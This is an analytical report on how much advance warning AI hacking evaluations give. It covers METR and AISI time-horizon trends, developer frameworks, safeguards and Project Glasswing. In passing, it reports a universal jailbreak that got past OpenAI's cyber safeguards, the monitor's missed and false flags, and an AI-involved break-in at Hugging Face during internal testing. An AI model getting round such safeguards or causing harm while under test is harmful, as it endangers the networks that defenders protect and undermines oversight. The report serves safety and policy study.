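AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. In the example, a government using the November estimate would have expected 13 months of usable notice. Using the February estimate, it would have expected only 3 months, even though the alarm and the danger level were unchanged.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Three doublings | Usable notice in the example |
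|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025, hacking | 8 months | 24 months | 13 months |
| AISI, February 2026, hacking | 4.7 months | 14.1 months | 3.1 months |
| AISI's analysis of METR's results, software | 4.2 months | 12.6 months | 1.6 months |
| METR, November 2026, largely software | 3.6 months | 10.8 months | None |

METR's own estimates of the doubling time fell similarly. The average for 2019 to 2025 was 212 days, or 7 months, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. In January 2026, METR added tasks and changed its testing infrastructure. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that these changes alone cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

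Part of the fall therefore comes from measurement. Estimates that start in 2023 or 2024 also leave out slower years, so they would be shorter than the long-run average even if progress had not sped up again since. The success rates differ too, since AISI's February estimate is for 80% reliability and METR usually reports 50%. Still, AISI's figure for hacking and its figure from METR's software results, which come from separate sets of tasks, both cover the period since late 2024 and differ by only half a month.

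### AISI's trend and its longest tasks

AISI's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can be used to check the trend against later results. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times the model's 16-minute horizon. That is about 5.5 doublings, or 26 months at 4.7 months each. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so on this trend models would have reached a 12-hour horizon in late 2027. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had solved all of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, under the same token cap, by May 2026, within about 8 months of Sonnet 4.5's release.

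The comparison may exaggerate the departure from the trend, because Sonnet 4.5 was probably not the best hacking model of its time. AISI calls it "sub-cyber-frontier" in its study of open models. But for on-trend progress to reach 12 hours in 8 months, the best model in September 2025 would have needed a horizon of about 3.7 hours, nearly 14 times that of Sonnet 4.5. That seems unlikely, since GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 26 minutes on METR's software tasks.

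The 12-hour end point is also uncertain, because a model with a shorter horizon could get a perfect record on six tasks. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were four hours, the rise from 16 minutes would still be 3.9 doublings, or 18 months of progress at the trend rate.

Together, the two corrections could remove most of the surprise. If the best model started at one hour and Mythos Preview reached only four hours, the rise was two doublings, which should take about 9 months. However, AISI fitted its trend to the best models available at each date, not to Sonnet 4.5, and still found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. The models probably did arrive early, but these tasks can't establish by how many months.

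### METR's six-month forecast

METR made a more explicit forecast when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could soon become dangerous by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving and gathering resources without human help. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either, so it asked how high the horizon could go in six months.

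METR resampled its data many times. From each sample, it estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting horizon for Codex-Max, then used them to project the horizon forward to April 2026. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally before the release. METR treated the 97.5th percentile of the projections, 13 hours 25 minutes, as a worst case. It believed that most other ways of extrapolating would also give horizons below 20 hours.

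In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The 16-hour figure exceeded the worst case METR had projected for a month later, and was about six times Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes.

Strictly speaking, this did not prove the forecast wrong, because METR had made it for OpenAI's models and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's. METR had also said that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. GPT-5.5 would be the best OpenAI model to check the forecast against, but in May METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still had no figure for it.

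A government that used the forecast to plan for AI in general would still have underestimated progress, because the growth rate came from one company's history and another company's model exceeded the forecast within four months. A forecast for a single developer can help judge that developer's next release, but attackers and defenders care about the best model from any developer.

It is unclear whether Mythos Preview also passed 20 hours. When METR added the result in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, estimated 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval. Its estimate of the jump, more than eight months of progress in two months, is still close to Epoch AI's 7-month lead, although the measures differ.

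METR might have struggled to confirm the worst case in its own six-month forecast, which had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November it had estimated that limit by imagining an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

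Earlier forecasts had also been too low. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that the model surpassed METR's projections in April 2025, with a horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes. Progress in OpenAI's models then slowed, and Codex-Max's horizon seven months later was less than twice as long. The pace picked up again over the winter, when METR's estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in ten weeks, although *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* cautions that the 12-hour figure is probably noisy. AI Productivity reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had to revise predictions made a month earlier.

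### Intervals between warnings and results

The intervals between actual results give another estimate of lead time, without a fitted curve. None of these intervals ends in a real catastrophe, so they measure how long one test result or statement came before a more serious one.

| Earlier sign | Later result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 cannot finish OpenAI's simulated shop attack without part of the solution code (April 2025) | Codex-Max passes without help (November 2025) | 7 months |
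| A model first completes one of AISI's expert tasks (April 2025) | The best models succeed in about 70% of attempts (April 2026) | 12 months |
| OpenAI expects models to reach High for cybersecurity in the near future (November 2025) | OpenAI first treats a model as High (February 2026) | 11 weeks |
| A model first finishes "The Last Ones", on a weakly defended network (April 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy, a better-secured network, in every run (November 2026) | 7 months |

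The shop attack shows why it is useful to test models with different amounts of help. o3's successes when given part of the code were a sign of danger in April 2025, seven months before a model succeeded without help. A pass-or-fail test would have given no warning, since GPT-5-Codex still failed two months before OpenAI reported that Codex-Max had passed.

For most observers, AISI's expert tier gave less than 12 months of warning. Only those who treated the first success as a warning had the full year. Models were still beginning to complete expert tasks in December 2025, so anyone who waited for regular successes had a few months at most.

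OpenAI based its November 2025 notice on its expectation that rapid improvement would continue, rather than on a saturated tier of its ladder. Codex-Max was below the company's threshold on the professional CTFs and on CVE-Bench. OpenAI's internal safety advisers also recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards. The prediction was correct, and the public had 11 weeks' notice.

Results on Zero Energy alone gave no warning, because models went from always failing it to always solving it in one step. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

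OpenAI had already warned about the Critical danger level in August, and had judged by means other than the Zero Energy range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet that threshold. AISI considers the results on the range consistent with that judgement.

Building time helps explain why models can saturate a new test on first use. Over five months of building, a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows 2.1-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.6-fold. If designers aim for tasks up to twice as long as the best model can manage when they start, models will have caught up by the day the test opens, even without a jump. To stay ahead for another year at the faster pace, the test would need tasks up to about 26 times as long as that model can manage.

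### Delays in testing and reporting

The example allowed one month to report and decide. Judging from METR's records, a month is sometimes more than enough and sometimes too short. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because testers have to set up access, choose a scaffold, run about a thousand attempts, restart those that break and check the successes for cheating. METR also lacks the capacity to test every important release.

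METR sometimes takes weeks to publish a result. It posted its figure for Codex-Max one day after OpenAI's system card appeared, but it tested Mythos Preview in March 2026 and posted the result on 8 May, at least five weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR published its figure on 4 February. METR's policy is to wait until a model is public and it has an estimate it can defend. This protects developers' secrets and avoids false alarms, but it reduces the advance warning that the results give.

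Constantin reports that AISI finished testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026 and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. AISI had the results much earlier, so the delay mainly affected companies and those governments without their own access.

These dates matter because a month is a third of the 3 months left in the first version of the example. At the faster pace, there is a small shortfall. Even if reporting and decisions were instant, there would be less than a month of usable notice, which is still too little to do much with.

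### How soon others caught up

A capability that only one company has is less dangerous if that company restricts who can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. It estimated that it would be 6 to 18 months before another AI company released a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. That would have given defenders a second period of notice, in which they could use the model before most attackers had anything like it.

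GPT-5.5 nearly matched the weaker Mythos Preview checkpoint within weeks, so Anthropic's estimate was wrong for that checkpoint. It was also wrong, but by less, for the stronger checkpoint that Anthropic's partners were using.

When GPT-5.5 arrived, OpenAI also put strict safeguards on the public version and offered a less restricted one only to approved defenders. With both companies limiting access, much of the remaining protection depended on their safeguards and on how long it would take for an equally capable model without safeguards to appear.

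Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the earliest closed model with similar scores and comparing release dates.

| Open-weight model | Matching closed model, short hacking tasks | Matching closed model, "The Last Ones" |
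|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI puts the open models' overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap is larger on the long attack than on the short tasks, but AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

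If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns against projecting the lag forward in this way, because the models it compared came before the spring jump and open developers may take longer to reproduce a large advance. However, Kimi K3 had finished "The Last Ones" once by the end of July, when Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

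Safeguards and price did little to limit the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when AISI asked again. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

For people defending ordinary networks, the lag between closed and open-weight models may be more useful than the warning the ladder gives. They can treat the first strong result from a closed model as an alarm and expect several months before anyone can run something similar without restrictions. This works only if the closed models' safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights. The lag also shortened by about 2 or 3 months in a year.

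### How long safeguards and repairs take

Whether 3 months is enough depends on what people have to do in that time. A developer can change access to a model it hosts quite quickly. When OpenAI expanded its programme for approved defenders on 10 August 2026, it required individual users to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September, three weeks later. OpenAI also promised better monitoring within weeks in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

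Building safeguards from scratch seems to take longer. In September 2025, two months before it gave its notice and more than four months before the first High model, OpenAI had trained GPT-5-Codex to refuse requests for malware and begun to expand its monitoring of misuse. The 11 weeks after the notice were enough to extend this work, but that is only weak evidence of how a developer would manage without such a head start.

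Repairing software involves many more people. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it trained for security work, to look for flaws in widely used programs. In the core of one popular operating system, the model found more than 400 flaws that could let an intruder gain greater control of a machine. It also found at least five in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database. In August OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix them, and it gave no date for finishing.

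The maintainers of that operating system would have to fix more than four flaws a day to clear 400 in three months. Many of the flaws may have a common cause, and AI can help write the repairs, so the work could take less time than 400 separate repairs normally would. But maintainers also have to check that each repair breaks nothing else, and then the owners of the affected machines have to install it.

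AI speeds up the search more clearly than it speeds up those later steps. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, the security firm that helped AISI build Zero Energy, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished some research in under a day after earlier models had failed at it for several weeks. Google fixed a serious flaw that the model found in Chrome's JavaScript engine before OpenAI announced it. A large company with its own security staff can probably make good use of a few months' notice, but a hospital or small firm that depends on others for its software may still be waiting for repairs when those months end.

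## Acting when a ladder may give no notice

A developer that starts building safeguards only when a ladder gives its alarm will sometimes start too late. The argument against relying on ladders in this way runs as follows:

1. One release can pass both the alarm level and the danger level.
2. Nobody can predict the date of such a release.
3. Safeguards take longer to build than the time between the last model below the danger level and the first one above it.
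4. Developers therefore can't wait for a ladder's alarm before they act.

Single releases have made jumps large enough to pass two levels at once. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. No model clearly saturated several hacking tiers in one step, but a model can pass two levels without saturating them.

Forecasters have predicted the direction of progress better than its timing. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models were likely to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* notes that the company didn't say when this would happen or which type of model would reach that level.

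The claim about safeguards also fits OpenAI's experience. OpenAI describes its first safeguards for a High model as the result of an intensive effort lasting months. GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, fell short of High, and GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all the tests by 5 February 2026, about two months later at most. OpenAI therefore had to start work on the safeguards before it had a model that passed the tests.

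A developer can lengthen the gap by keeping a model in-house until the safeguards work, which prevents outsiders from misusing it. But a late alarm can still do more than cost the developer money, because a model can do harm while its developer is testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Holding back one company's model also doesn't reduce the risk from a rival's.

### The case for keeping ladders

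Ladder results gave OpenAI a reason to prepare early. It cited the rise from 27% to 76% on its professional CTFs when it explained its preparations in December 2025. The scores couldn't show when a High model would arrive, but they supported a public warning eight weeks before one arrived.

According to Axios, OpenAI had given a similar warning about greater bioweapons risk in June 2025, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. Both warnings were right. The ladders may not be the only reason, though, because OpenAI could also see how its unreleased models were developing.

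Ladders also show what a model still lacks. OpenAI could tell that GPT-5.2-Codex was stronger than earlier models but not consistent enough for High. Measuring how far Astra had moved ahead of Sol required earlier scores on the same tasks. The argument above is a good reason not to use a ladder as the only trigger, but it doesn't make the measurements less useful.

### Preparing before the alarm

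In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. It was training models to refuse harmful requests, improving its monitoring, hiring experts to attack its defences and planning special access for defenders.

Testing safeguards early helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. In December, testers began attacking a new monitoring system attached to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and by January they were using GPT-5.2-Codex. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed the High tests in February, OpenAI already had a monitor and a list of ways to get past it.

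False alarms do fairly little harm at this stage, because preparation takes staff time but needn't restrict customers. The testers spent 3,526 hours on the monitor, roughly two years of work for one person. Most of that work was still useful when GPT-5.2-Codex fell short, because the next model needed the same safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach for a general-purpose model released a month later.

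A company that has prepared for one danger level can still be unready for the next. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

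### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

OpenAI used "canary thresholds" to decide whether to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. These are pass marks that any truly High model should be able to reach. To choose the tests, OpenAI studied past cyber attacks that had caused severe harm. Each had required three skills, which OpenAI matched to its tests: finding advanced exploits (professional CTFs), automating a whole attack (the cyber range) and working consistently (CVE-Bench).

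Under this rule, a model that fails any of the three tests is below High, and as a precaution OpenAI treats a model that passes all three as High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all. OpenAI applied the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model was High and the model still failed three cyber range scenarios.

The rule is only as reliable as the evidence from a failed test. A dangerous model could fail a canary test, and so be cleared, because it was given too few tokens or poor agent software, as Irregular's first results for Codex-Max suggest.

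Acting despite uncertainty probably helped in February, because a company that demanded proof could have pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex's score of zero on CyScenarioBench and released the model without the new safeguards.

But the February alarm didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI took its framework to require safeguards for internal use only if a High model could also work on its own for long periods, and it had no robust test of that ability. Its monitoring didn't cover every training and testing run that used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging from later tests, the safeguards the company already had on its public products would have prevented the incident had they been in use where the break-in began.

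Much of the harm from these safeguards' mistakes falls on legitimate users. OpenAI's monitor first picks out content about cybersecurity, then uses a reasoning model to decide whether it is risky. The table shows how the reasoning model performed on deliberately difficult cases.

| Content | Risky cases caught | Flagged cases that were actually risky |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
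| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the flagged responses were therefore acceptable. The rates in ordinary use could be quite different, because these cases included borderline requests and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. Users whose work looks risky may get a less capable model or have to prove their identity. OpenAI also warns that false alarms add to reviewers' workload and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

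The safeguards also let some harmful requests through. In about ten hours, AISI developed a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. With up to 200 tries per request, it worked on 78% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's test set. An early alarm gives a company time to build defences, but these safeguards were still weak against a skilled attacker.

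### Pausing work on a model already built

A pause is useful even when a ladder gives no notice, because a developer can still pause after training a dangerous model. OpenAI tested Astra in early August 2026, concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

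The alarm therefore came four weeks before the public release, and OpenAI used that time to strengthen and test its protections. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

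If the Astra alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost several weeks of work on parts of the project, but the new isolation and monitoring would still have been useful for its other models. Users would have lost more if the restrictions had stayed in place, because OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security.

Competition makes long pauses harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that approach with company plans and separate recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic can still choose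 to pause. The argument about competitors is weaker against a four-week delay than against one with no end date.

### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

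Some partners made good use of the time. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model found in a comparable scan. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that models including Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Heavy spending probably explains part of these results.

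The head start was short compared with the time repairs take. Anthropic describes a long-standing convention of keeping a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. A flaw that a partner found on the first day would normally have become public by 6 July. By the end of July, Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones" once. Defenders had time for little more than one full round of finding and fixing flaws before an open-weight model weaker than Mythos Preview could sometimes complete the same attack.

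Besides paying for the usage credits, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme. Defenders without access had to wait. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. It said that a general release would require safeguards it had not yet built, and that it knew of no other developer that had built them.

Even if Anthropic had overestimated the danger, the effort would not have been entirely wasted, because the repaired flaws would have stayed repaired. But the false alarm would still have kept a useful model from most defenders. Maintainers also have to sort through the reports, whether or not attackers are close to the same capability.

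### Testing during training

Publishing checkpoint results during training would have made the rise to Mythos Preview look less abrupt, since its early checkpoint was much weaker than the April version. This would probably have given weeks of extra notice rather than months, and only to people with access to the results.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test of a harmless checkpoint had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Repeating a test with a suspicious result before acting would reduce this problem, but tests that use tens of millions of tokens per attempt are expensive to repeat.

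OpenAI's framework calls for testing a checkpoint during development only if forecasts and its analysis of possible harms suggest a severe risk before release. Google looks for large changes in ability in various checkpoints at the end of a post-training run, which follows a model's initial training. These checks rely on a model's size, origin and general test scores. Google may add shorter versions of its early-warning tests, but its framework doesn't require them at every checkpoint. Anthropic's policy sets no fixed schedule for checkpoint tests.

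### Alarms with a safety margin

An alarm set well below the danger level gives people more time, but it also goes off for more models that are harmless. On OpenAI's original professional tier, an alarm at 15% would have gone off for o1-preview in September 2024, five months before deep research reached 47%. The final o1 then scored 13%, which could have persuaded people that the first alarm was a mistake.

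A margin gives early warning only if weaker models get some measurable score, and Sol got none on Zero Energy. To get such a score, testers would need easier versions of the range or partial credit for the steps that lead to success.

Google sets its alert thresholds with the next full assessment in mind. This is the right aim for a ladder that has to give usable notice, but Google's framework doesn't fix the size of the margin. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, including biological weapons, but not for hacking. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, which makes it less dependent on the alerts.

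Anthropic's early policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to give warning well before growing models became dangerous. According to the policy's history in Anthropic (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

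### Forecasts on a continuous scale

Evaluators can also forecast when models will reach a given score on a continuous scale, instead of waiting for them to pass a tier. The trend in Epoch AI's combined hacking index would have given defenders a date to prepare by, but Mythos Preview arrived about seven months before that date.

A planner could allow for early arrival by subtracting a margin from the forecast date. Covering all of Epoch AI's interval would have required a 13-month margin. If progress had then followed the trend, defenders would have finished their preparations more than a year early. Making software repairs early would do little harm, since they were needed anyway, but imposing restrictions that block legitimate work so far ahead of need would do much more.

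Forecasts have a limited role in the three companies' frameworks. OpenAI uses them to decide whether to test during development, and Google may test more often if progress is fast. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from automation, but that measure doesn't apply to hacking.

### What the current frameworks require

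The table compares the frameworks' provisions for hacking, based on OpenAI's version of April 2025, Google's of April 2026 and Anthropic's of July 2026.

| Provision | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger level for hacking | Yes, High and Critical | Yes | None in its table of thresholds |
| Action before the danger level | Starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to reach it | Sets an alert threshold and plans a response when a model reaches it | No hacking alarm |
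| Testing checkpoints | If forecasts and threat models justify it | General checks after post-training; hacking tests optional | No fixed schedule |
| Limits until safeguards are ready | No release at High; development stops at Critical until the company has set safeguard standards | No external release unless the remaining risk is acceptable | No limit tied to a hacking threshold |

None of the three requires its developer to treat every new model as dangerous or to give defenders access first. OpenAI's planning in December 2025 and Project Glasswing both went beyond these rules. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model could improve at hacking as much as Mythos Preview did without crossing any listed threshold for that skill.

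Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra updates when a new model is significantly more capable in areas related to chemical and biological weapons, automated research, or potential sabotage by AI systems. A large improvement only in hacking wouldn't require an extra update, so the response would depend on the company's judgement, as it did in April.
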